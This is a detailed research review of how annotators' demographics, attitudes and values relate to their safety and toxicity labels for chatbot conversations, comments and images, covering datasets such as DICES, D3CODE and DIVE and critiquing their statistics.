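In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed to record how safety judgements vary across a population. They started with about 8,000 conversations of up to five turns, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They chose 350, with roughly equal numbers that earlier annotators had called safe and unsafe. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three generations and four ethnic categories.

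Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, typically spending about two minutes on each and nearly 12 hours in total. They answered 16 questions: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political controversy and two on matters such as endorsing a brand or celebrity. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall judgement of the conversation was "unsafe". If a rater gave no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the overall judgement was "unsure".

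When a single "yes" is enough to label a conversation unsafe, small errors add up, as they may have done in the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues. With 16 questions, a 1% rate of wrong "yes" answers would label about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe, so a group could look more worried about safety because its members answer "yes" a little more readily.

The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. According to a later analysis of the data, they also looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, and checked each of them by hand. That check may have removed a few people whose views were sincere but rare. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123 raters in their study of DICES-350, while the published agreement figures for ethnic groups come from the 104.

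A second set, DICES-990, has 990 conversations and 173 raters, 93 in India and 80 in the United States. Each rater judged only some of the conversations, using 24 questions instead of 16.

### The crowd and the experts

The 104 raters gave 36,400 overall ratings, of which just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. For each conversation, one expert who writes safety guidelines also proposed a gold label, and a panel of five such experts checked it. The crowd's majority label differed from the gold label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the gold label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe, and on 4% the reverse.

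The crowd was lenient even though the one-"yes" rule should have pushed it towards unsafe. This is partly because the crowd's label was a majority vote, so a conversation that 45% of raters marked unsafe still counted as safe. The experts also knew the company's policies. Neither explanation involves demographics, and a developer who replaced the experts with a demographically balanced crowd would have changed far more than the raters' backgrounds.

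### Agreement inside and outside a group

If members of a group share a view of safety, they should agree with one another more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, turned this idea into a measure called the group association index, or GAI:

GAI = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

The GAI divides Krippendorff's alpha by cross-replication reliability, which Wong and colleagues used to compare cities. A GAI of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference. Above 1, members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and below 1 they agree more with outsiders.

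To test whether a GAI could be due to chance, the researchers kept the labels in place, shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the index. They repeated this many times and counted how often a random group looked as distinctive as the real one. This method avoids wrongly treating one person's 350 labels as 350 independent pieces of evidence.

The table gives their results for DICES-350, with the number of people behind each.

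| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Agreement with everyone else | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Latine (of Latin American background) | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
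| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |

Agreement is low in every group. Latine women, the most cohesive group, have an alpha of only 0.238, so two of them often disagree about the same conversation. Neither age nor gender alone produced a significant GAI.

Prabhakaran's team examined 20 groups: three generations, two genders, five ethnic categories and the ten combinations of ethnicity and gender. Six had a GAI significantly different from 1 at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so it probably doesn't explain all six. But only the result for White men remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and it is based on nine people.

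A high GAI also does not show how the group differs. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the cohesion of White men to their tendency to say "safe". White men said "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for the whole pool. That explains high raw agreement better than it explains a high alpha, which is corrected for chance. The choice of measure can even reverse the ranking of groups. White raters as a whole tied for the lowest alpha, but Aroyo's team found that they agreed significantly more than other groups when agreement was measured as the share of raters who gave the most popular answer.

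The researchers recommend using the highest GAI on each dimension to decide how to diversify a pool of raters, so they put ethnicity and gender ahead of age for this task. However, the highest of ten noisy figures from small groups will usually exceed the highest of three from larger groups, even if no group is distinctive. The rule therefore favours dimensions with more groups.

### Ethnicity and gender together

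GRASP measures cohesion, whereas *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) examines more directly which groups are more likely to call a conversation unsafe. It combines both DICES sets, giving 1,340 conversations, 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings.

The researchers used a multilevel model, which gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline, because some raters are stricter than others and some conversations are plainly worse. The model then estimates how much a rater's ethnicity, gender, age and education shift the answer towards "unsafe". It is Bayesian, so it combines the data with mild starting assumptions and returns a range of plausible values for each effect. Given the data and those assumptions, a 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

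The paper reports effects as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 2 would raise a 33% chance of a less safe answer to 50%.

When the model allowed the effect of gender to differ by ethnicity, women's odds of giving a less safe answer were about 1.27 times men's among White raters and about 0.59 times men's among East Asian raters. The ratio of those two gaps is 0.465, with a credible interval from 0.23 to 0.93. Homan and colleagues describe this as East Asian women being 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, but 0.465 compares two gender gaps, and it is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. South Asian women appeared stricter than South Asian men by a wider margin than among White raters, but the interval for the ratio of those gaps, 0.87 to 2.83, includes 1, which would mean the gaps were equal.

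The pool had only 24 East Asian raters, men and women together. GRASP's figures also weaken the case that Asian women share a common view, since the nine in DICES-350 agreed with one another less than with everyone else. They could be lenient on average and still disagree about which conversations are unsafe. The "Asian" category in DICES-350 probably also mixes East and South Asian raters, who were at opposite ends in Homan's model.

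Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity matters mainly in combination with other traits. However, their simpler model, which leaves out combinations, shows substantial differences between ethnic groups. South Asian raters had 3.08 times the odds of White raters (interval 2.17 to 4.39), and East Asian raters had 0.53 times (0.36 to 0.77). But the model has no term for country, and many of the South Asian raters presumably worked in India, so the result could reflect nationality, the local contractor or the way managers there explained the task.

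### Whether the pattern holds on other conversations

A group difference that appears on one set of conversations may not appear on another. DICES was labelled in three phases, two on the 990 conversations and a third on the 350, which included more content that experts judged unsafe. From the first phase to the third, the odds of a less safe answer rose 3.31 times as much for South Asian raters as for White raters. Homan and colleagues suggested that raters of colour might react more strongly to harmful content.

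The phases also differed in who took part and how many questions they answered, so the researchers instead tested the idea using the experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. The difference between South Asian and White raters became small and uncertain. Only Indigenous raters clearly reacted more strongly to severe content. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters.

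The paper also highlights that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education had 3.12 times the odds of a less safe answer, but the interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, and the estimate depends on only some of the ten raters who identified as Indigenous. It should be treated as a hypothesis to test in a larger study.

The evidence on age is no more reliable. The estimates show younger raters calling more conversations unsafe, but one passage in the paper describes the opposite pattern. The two papers that used the same 104 raters also report different age breakdowns. Aroyo's team counts 49 in Generation Z and 27 in Generation X or older, while Prabhakaran's team counts 34 and 42.

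A group's view cannot be reliably inferred from a conversation chosen because the groups disagreed about it. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for the "lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Of 23 Black raters, 70% marked this unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. The history of racist violence in the United States makes a group difference plausible, but with groups of this size, a gap that large would arise by chance in roughly 2% of conversations, or about seven of the 350.

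Individual raters also varied in strictness. In a model without demographic information, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.3 times the odds of giving a less safe answer. In a model with all the demographic traits and their combinations, the figure was still about 2.2. The two models may not cover exactly the same people, because 44 raters did not report their ethnicity, but the comparison suggests that most differences in strictness are between people of the same background.

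### Twenty-one countries

DICES-350 covers one country. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate how offensive 4,554 English social media comments were on a five-point scale. Each person rated 35 comments plus five obviously harmless ones as a check, and anyone who failed the check was excluded. At least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants saw a short definition of extremely offensive language, and the other half relied on their own idea of it.

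GRASP includes the same data, and its agreement scores by region are as follows.

| Region | Alpha within the region | Agreement with other regions | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.15 |
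| India and its neighbours | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| China and culturally related countries | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

The first three results survive correction for multiple tests and, with more than 500 people in each region, are much firmer than anything in DICES about White men or Asian women. The effects are small, though. A GAI of 1.36 means that two people from Sub-Saharan Africa have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.142, compared with 0.104 for one of them paired with someone from elsewhere. Agreement is low partly because the researchers chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people.

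The most dramatic figures come from much smaller groups. The 41 raters who gave a gender other than man or woman had a GAI of 2.17, and Prabhakaran and colleagues advise giving such raters priority in recruitment. The comments came in about 130 batches, so if participants were assigned at random, only about six pairs from this group would have rated the same comments. That is too few for the figure to justify the advice, though there may be other good reasons to recruit these raters.

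Davani and colleagues also show comments on which the regions split evenly. Most people in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found a comment about transgender athletes and feminism offensive, while most in the other four regions didn't. But a regional majority could be two people out of three. If each region's verdict were decided by a coin toss, 27% of comments would split the regions four to four.

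The same problem affects a broader finding, that comments mentioning a gender, religion or sexual orientation divided the regions most. The researchers measured division by the standard deviation of the regions' majority votes, which averaged 0.47 for these comments and 0.41 for comments chosen because they were likely to divide people. If the votes are coded as 0 and 1, deciding each region's vote by coin toss would give about 0.46. Comments that mention these identities may divide people within each region as much as they divide the regions from one another.

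People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said about 6% of the time that they didn't understand a comment, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere, although the comments were in English. Women did so slightly more often than men. The analysis dropped these answers, so some groups lost more of their ratings than others. Participants outside the English-speaking countries also had to read and write English well, so they may not be typical of their region.

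### Harmful images

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built DIVE, a similar dataset for images. Each of its 1,000 items pairs an AI-generated image with its prompt and shows violence, sexual content or bias. The researchers used the recruitment site Prolific to find 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, which combined two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After attention checks, 637 people remained. Each person rated about 50 images on a five-point scale for how harmful they personally found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Every image received about 32 responses, and overall agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.24.

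The paper reports differences as the probability that a person from one group gives a higher score than a person from another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman scores higher than a man | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| A Black rater scores higher than a White rater | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| A Generation Z rater scores higher than a Generation X rater | 0.503 | 0.502 |

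All of these differences are statistically significant, but with 31,980 responses even a very small difference can be. The age difference is too small to matter in practice. The largest difference is between Black and White raters, and even there, someone who always guessed that the Black rater would give the higher score would be right only 57% of the time. The gaps are narrower for harm to others, which suggests that people from different groups agree more about what offends the public than about what offends them personally.

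Averages can't show whether a group is stricter about everything or flags particular images, so the researchers simulated small safety reviews. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted which images only the group would have flagged. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images noted in at least half of the draws.

For each type of image, women flagged 9 to 14 that men passed, and they also flagged most of the images that men flagged. That looks like a difference in strictness, with both genders ranking the images in much the same way. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latine and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed, and White raters passed 17 that others flagged. The disagreement between ethnic groups is instead concentrated on a type of content that is often about the raters' own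 group, but it affects only about one bias image in 18.

Each image had only about six raters from any one ethnic group, so every draw of five across the simulation's 100 repetitions included nearly the same people. Stable results across those repetitions don't show that six other Black raters would flag the same images.

The most cohesive groups in DIVE were Black members of Generation Z, with a GAI of 1.39, and Black millennials, with 1.30. Both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and they are better supported than those for the combinations in DICES because each group had around 40 people. They also suggest that a broad category can hide a pattern, since Generation Z as a whole had a GAI of 1.04.

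Rastogi and colleagues also found that company-style policy raters missed many images, particularly biased ones, that the diverse raters considered harmful. This result is partly due to how the images were chosen, because the researchers gave priority to cases where opinion was split and the submitter had called the image unsafe but most policy raters had not. They also didn't know the policy raters' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of background from that of training.

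### Studies that find little or nothing

Results for gender are the least consistent. *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), an early study of toxicity labels, found that women scored comments slightly less toxic than men did, by 0.043 points on average. In DIVE, women found images slightly more harmful than men did. In DICES, Homan's simpler model estimated women's odds of giving a less safe answer at 1.25 times men's, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.59. The direction of the gap seems to depend on the material, so a developer can't correct for gender with a fixed adjustment.

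Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks*, looked for gender differences in several benchmarks, including emotion judgements and tasks usually considered objective. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey on annotator disagreement, cites their work as evidence that demographic traits don't consistently explain labels for word similarity, sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. That makes sense for tasks where no group has much at stake, but it is weak evidence about hate speech labels.

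Demographic groups can also disagree on tasks that sound neutral. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite earlier work on sentiment that found systematic disagreement between racial groups but not between men and women. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, also found differences between demographic groups when people identified arguments in text. They attributed these differences to characteristics of the groups because task difficulty didn't explain them. Their dataset has many annotators but few texts, so the result could depend on which texts they chose.

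*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women, or between age groups, in how they labelled tweets for sexism. Ethnicity and region did matter, and annotators from Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of the comparison group of calling a tweet sexist. The study attributes 92% of the variation to the tweets. If that were right, by a rough calculation any two annotators should agree at least 87% of the time, but the study also reports that men's and women's majority labels matched on only 74% of tweets. The tweets probably matter more than the annotators' backgrounds, but by less than the 92% figure suggests.

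Researchers can test only the traits recorded in a dataset. *Who and What?* (2026) compares four datasets with information about annotators. All four include gender and age, but only D3CODE includes country. Finding no effect of gender or age therefore doesn't rule out an effect of nationality, religion or caste. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that their categories omit some that matter in particular regions.

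The most direct test is whether demographic facts help a model predict the labels of people whose answers it has never seen. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual annotators' ratings from the text alone, and then from the text plus facts such as age and gender. For new annotators, the extra facts barely improved the predictions. A better model might extract more from them, but this result fits the wide variation among individuals in DICES. It also illustrates what *Beyond Consensus* calls the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if A and B, the annotators who disagreed about the chatbot's deflection, had different backgrounds, the company would have little reason to think that those backgrounds caused the disagreement.

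## Do personal views predict labels better than demographics?

Annotators' attitudes can predict their labels much better than gender or ethnicity does, but mainly when the attitudes concern the subject of the text. Across harmful-language data as a whole, the advantage is small or absent. Neither attitudes nor demographics are enough to confidently predict how one person will label one item.

### Attitudes and three kinds of post

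Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies in the United States. In one, 641 crowd workers rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts. Five posts contained swearing that targeted no group, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among Black Americans), and five were anti-Black, such as "Where is white history month?"

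The workers then filled in questionnaires on seven attitudes. The questionnaire on racist beliefs measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. The other six covered support for unrestricted offensive speech, belief that hate speech harms its targets, traditionalism, empathy, altruism, and language purism (the belief that there is one correct English).

The table gives the correlation between each trait and a worker's average rating of the anti-Black posts. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The figures for gender and race were converted from the published gaps between groups.

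| Trait | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Language purism | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Being a woman | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Being Black and not White | 0.10 | Not significant |

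Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, so racist beliefs account for about 26% of the differences between workers in how offensive they found these posts, compared with 2.5% for gender and 1% for race. The shares can't be added together, because people who hold one of these attitudes often hold several.

The 26% is less surprising given that the questionnaires and the labelling task overlap. Someone who denies on a questionnaire that racial inequality exists expresses much the same view when they see nothing racist in a complaint about the lack of a white history month. Workers also filled in the questionnaires after rating, so some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to fit the labels they had just given.

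Attitudes predicted ratings of the other posts much less well. For African American English, the strongest correlation was 0.09, between racist beliefs and ratings of racism, and Black and White workers' ratings did not differ significantly. For swearing, the strongest was 0.25, with traditionalism. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did and the swearing more offensive, so a developer can't treat conservative workers as lenient or strict across all posts.

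The other study was closer to an ordinary annotation project. It had 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post, and it measured each attitude with a single question. On anti-Black posts, annotators with stronger racist beliefs again gave lower ratings, but the associations were weak, and the link between ratings and support for offensive speech was borderline. On posts in African American English, conservatives gave higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism.

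### Experience of harassment

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people in the United States to each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. They estimated how much each of a rater's traits changed the odds of a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher, with the other traits held constant.

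| Trait | Compared with | Odds of a toxic rating |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Is a parent | Is not | 1.33 |
| Ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Thinks toxic content is very often a problem | Thinks it is not a problem | 1.13 |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) |
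| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

If a person who had never been a target of toxic content called 30% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar person who had been a target would call about 39% toxic. By the same calculation, having witnessed toxic content would lower the 30% to 25%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets empathise with other victims and that witnesses become desensitised.

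The first result may also arise partly because people who are quick to see toxicity label more comments toxic and remember more attacks in the messages they have received. This can't explain the second result, because the same people should also report witnessing more toxic content, and those who reported witnessing it labelled fewer comments toxic.

In this study, personal views did not clearly predict labels better than demographics. Sexual orientation and gender identity mattered more than the belief that toxic content is a problem. Religious commitment could count as either a view or a demographic trait. Politics made little difference, unlike in Sap's studies, perhaps because the comments covered many subjects and conservatives were stricter about some and more lenient about others.

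### What values add once country is known

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) used the D3CODE ratings from 21 countries to separate the effect of people's values from that of where they live. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. Participants had also completed a questionnaire that scored them from 1 to 5 on each of six moral values.

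Two of the values, care (concern about harm to others) and purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination), helped to explain the differences between regions. Among people in the same country, offensiveness ratings on a five-point scale were 0.14 higher for each extra point on care and 0.05 higher for each extra point on purity. Ratings within a region had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 to 1.5, so both effects are small.

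Davani and colleagues estimated a larger effect for a country's average care score (0.27) than for an individual's own score, but the country estimate was uncertain, partly because there were only 21 countries. Their conclusion that individual values matter more than national ones relies on the country effect not being significant.

Grouping annotators by values instead of region gave mixed results. In the D3CODE paper, Davani and colleagues sorted annotators into six groups by moral outlook and calculated the group association index for each. One group scored 1.46, higher than any region. Four scored close to 1, and the last scored 0.75.

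### Group averages and individual people

Most of these results are group averages, so applying them to individuals risks the ecological fallacy. A difference between groups can be almost certainly real and still be nearly useless for predicting how an individual annotator will label.

Suppose 5,000 religious and 5,000 non-religious annotators rate the same large set of comments. The religious annotators' average rating is 2.6, the others' is 2.4, and the standard deviation between people within each group is 1. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of √(1/5,000 + 1/5,000) = 0.02, so it is ten standard errors from zero and almost certainly real.

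Religion explains only about 1% of the variation between people. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 2.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, while the variance within them is 1, and 0.01/1.01 is about 1%. A religious annotator picked at random would give higher ratings than a non-religious one about 56% of the time. Using religion to guess a person's average rating would reduce the typical error by only half a percent. With 50,000 people in each group, the difference would be even more certain, but religion would still explain 1% of the variation.

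Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual labels. They used 111,780 of Kumar's ratings, from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. They then added a component shared by all members of a group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

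Grouping annotators by their real demographics predicted their labels no better than grouping them at random. On a scale where 100 is perfect, predictions for men scored 67.7 with real gender groups, 67.6 with random groups and 68.0 with no groups. The corresponding scores for women were 62.3, 62.4 and 62.2. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was significant.

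These models already had about 20 labels from each person, so the result mainly shows that demographics don't improve predictions when a model has someone's earlier labels. Demographics could still help predict the labels of a new annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one trait at a time, and they accept that combinations of traits might do better.

### How much of the variation known traits explain

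Hu and Collier (2024) estimated in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that all the recorded information about annotators, including attitudes and habits where available, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten datasets. In a survey of American voters, the same kind of information explained 71.9% of the variation in how people voted for president in 2012.

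These percentages include variation between texts, which can't cause two people to disagree about the same text. The last column below uses the published figures to exclude that variation.

| Data | Explained by annotator traits | Explained by the text | Unexplained | Traits' share, leaving out the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10% |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14% |
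| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11% |
| Acceptability of everyday behaviour | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 15% |

Even by this more generous measure, known traits leave at least 85% of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest must come from annotators' inconsistency, which no description of them could predict.

Known traits explain 3.6% to 10.6% of the variation in labels in the three datasets that record attitudes, and 0.5% to 9.7% in the seven that record only demographic traits. The comparison is weak because the tasks differ, but it gives no sign that a few questions about attitudes greatly improve the predictions.

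The 4.5% for Sap's data is hard to compare with the 26% for racist beliefs, because the 26% refers to each person's average over five posts about race and the 4.5% refers to single ratings of all kinds of post. Hu and Collier also assumed that each trait has the same effect on every text. If racist beliefs lower ratings of anti-Black posts and raise ratings of African American English, the two effects partly cancel and their estimate is too low. They acknowledge that their method also leaves out interactions between traits.

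*Who and What?* allowed the effect of an annotator's traits to vary with the text. It analysed two datasets in full, one on offensiveness and the other on hate speech. In both, no annotator trait had a clear effect on its own once the model gave every annotator and every item a separate baseline. On offensiveness, five of the seven clear effects came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. One of the other two was an interaction with age, in which hateful words influenced older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'.

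The method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have missed some weak ones. The paper still reports a strong role for attitudes in all four of its datasets, but the pattern of effects varied considerably between them.

### Predicting one annotator

People's past labels are the most useful guide to how they will label in future. *Beyond Demographics* found demographic facts of little use for predicting an individual's ratings, but got much better predictions by training language models on that person's own labels.

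*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) found that short written descriptions of a rater's values held more information than demographics. A language model wrote the descriptions from examples of the rater's own answers, and they kept at least 70% of the useful information in those examples. Because the descriptions summarise past labelling, the result doesn't show that people's own statements of their values would work as well.

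Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, used the same toxicity data as Orlikowski's team but reached the opposite conclusion. They combined all the recorded traits, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. Their best model scored 0.645 out of 1 on individual toxicity labels, compared with 0.543 for a model that had a separate output for each annotator and no demographic information. They argue that the earlier study found no gain because about 20 labels per person are too few to train thousands of separate outputs.

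That may be right, but their comparison doesn't show that group membership caused the gain. The five models did not include a single text-only model trained on everyone's individual labels, which would show how much of the improvement came from pooling the data. The test used new texts, but nearly all the annotators in the hate-speech test set, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test set, had also labelled training texts. A combination of seven or eight traits may fit only a few people, so the model could have learned the habits of particular individuals. A test on new annotators, with a control that shuffles whole profiles between people, would separate these explanations.

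### When annotators must follow rules

Nearly all of this evidence comes from descriptive annotation. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked annotators for their perceptions and gave no definition of toxicity. They acknowledge that detailed definitions could reduce the variation they found, but they cite evidence that some datasets using such definitions are biased against African American English.

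D3CODE is a limited test because only half of its participants saw a definition. Regions differed less in that half. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it. Most of the regional difference therefore remained, as we would expect from Röttger's result for short definitions.

Attitudes probably affect labels much less when annotators have long guidelines. In Röttger's experiment, annotators with the full guidelines seldom disagreed, so even if attitudes caused every remaining disagreement, they would affect few labels. But on items that the guidelines don't cover, attitudes could matter as much as they did in Sap's studies.

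High agreement under written guidelines can also come from the choice of annotators. Sap and colleagues note that some hate-speech projects selected crowd workers for their liberal ideology. A manager could easily attribute the workers' agreement to the guidelines when it came from a shared view of racism.

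## Is a disagreement a mistake, an unclear rule or a difference in values?

Annotators' backgrounds and attitudes leave most disagreement unexplained, so a company that wants to know why A and B disagreed about the deflection has to examine the disagreement itself. Oesterling and colleagues, who did their research at Apple, distinguish three causes.

An operational failure occurs when an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out incorrectly, for example by judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. The remedy is better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity occurs when a rule can be read in more than one way. For instance, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't make clear whether a teacher may quote a slur to explain it. The remedy is clearer wording. Value pluralism occurs when annotators hold different views of what is harmful. More training or better wording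 won't change those views, so someone has to decide whose view counts, or how to take account of several.

A company that misjudges the cause of a disagreement will choose the wrong fix. If it treats B's label as carelessness and retrains B, B will learn to give A's answer, but the vague word "endorse" will stay in the guidelines. If it treats a slip as a difference in values, it will keep an incorrect label.

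### Clarifying a rule can mean choosing a value

Unclear rules and differences in values are hard to separate. Oesterling and colleagues cite a principle from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models that replies should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is vague, and anyone who makes it precise has to decide whose idea of freedom or equality to adopt. The word "endorse" raises the same problem. To define it, the company must decide whether a chatbot owes the user an objection, and A and B might disagree about that too.

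Annotators can also depart from the gold label because they don't know what the experts know. In *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) compared the DICES crowd with the experts who set the gold labels. They point out that a company's policies may depend on sensitive or internal information that crowd workers never see. A rule can therefore be clear to the experts but not to crowd workers. Wang and colleagues prefer to treat the gap as a difference in expertise, because crowd workers also know things that experts don't. In one study they cite, community members recognised gang-related items in Twitter images that specially trained social work students had missed.

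### Inferring an annotator's rules from their labels

To find out how each annotator judges safety, Oesterling's team built what they call Annotator Policy Models. The method uses only the labels that annotators have already given, and on DICES it works as follows:

1. The researchers draw up a list of concepts that might affect safety. They used 54, including "threats of violence", "user: seeking validation or permission" and "model: changing the subject".
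2. A language model reads each conversation and marks which concepts it contains.
3. An algorithm fits a short list of rules to one annotator's labels. Each rule is a concept or a combination of concepts, and if any rule applies, the list predicts "unsafe". Otherwise it predicts "safe".
4. The researchers compare two annotators' lists and look at the rules that appear in only one of them.

In the invented case, B's list might include the rule "dangerous misinformation about law, health, or safety" together with "model: changing the subject", while A's list would not. The team also tried a version that gives each concept a weight of zero or more and predicts "unsafe" when the total is high enough.

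The tests mainly used five language models as annotators. On texts not used for fitting, the method's two versions predicted 71% to 83% of each annotator's labels, so the paper's headline figure of over 80% holds for only some of the tests. The rule lists caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that the annotator had labelled unsafe, so a list can miss much of what its annotator considers unsafe.

In another test, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The method correctly identified the difference, although disagreement about an entire topic is easy to detect. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite unsafe texts to remove the features that made them unsafe according to the fitted model, and asked the annotator to relabel them. The new label matched the prediction for most texts. But one rewrite turned instructions for posting a bomb into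 instructions for posting a gift, which would change almost anyone's label. The test is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe one annotator in particular.

The only human labels in these tests were the datasets' reference labels, not the labels of individual people. The method predicted the reference labels with about 90% accuracy in one dataset and 76% in the other.

### What the method found in DICES

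Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule list to each of the 123 DICES raters and another to the experts' gold labels. They then looked for rules that a rater had and the experts lacked, and found three patterns. They class judging the user's words as an operational failure, and objecting to deflections or to follow-up questions as policy ambiguity.

The chatbot in DICES often gives friendly, non-committal answers and asks the user to say more. Some raters thought these questions encouraged the user to continue with a harmful topic. The gold labels in the published examples were "safe", but the policy did not clearly cover follow-up questions.

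The method finds the rules, but the researchers decide which cause explains them. Someone who marks a conversation unsafe whenever the user is hateful may have misread the task, or may understand it and think that a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with a bigot. The method could fit the same rule in either case. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about, but not why. They also give an example of each pattern without counting the raters who fit it, so the relative importance of the three patterns is unknown.

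### Groups and the majority vote

The team also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. The rules for Millennials included one that was missing from the rules for Generation X and older raters. It covered conversations in which the chatbot responds kindly to a false claim and then changes the subject. In one such conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot eventually asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Most Millennials called this unsafe, while the older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, while those with no more than a high-school education labelled it safe.

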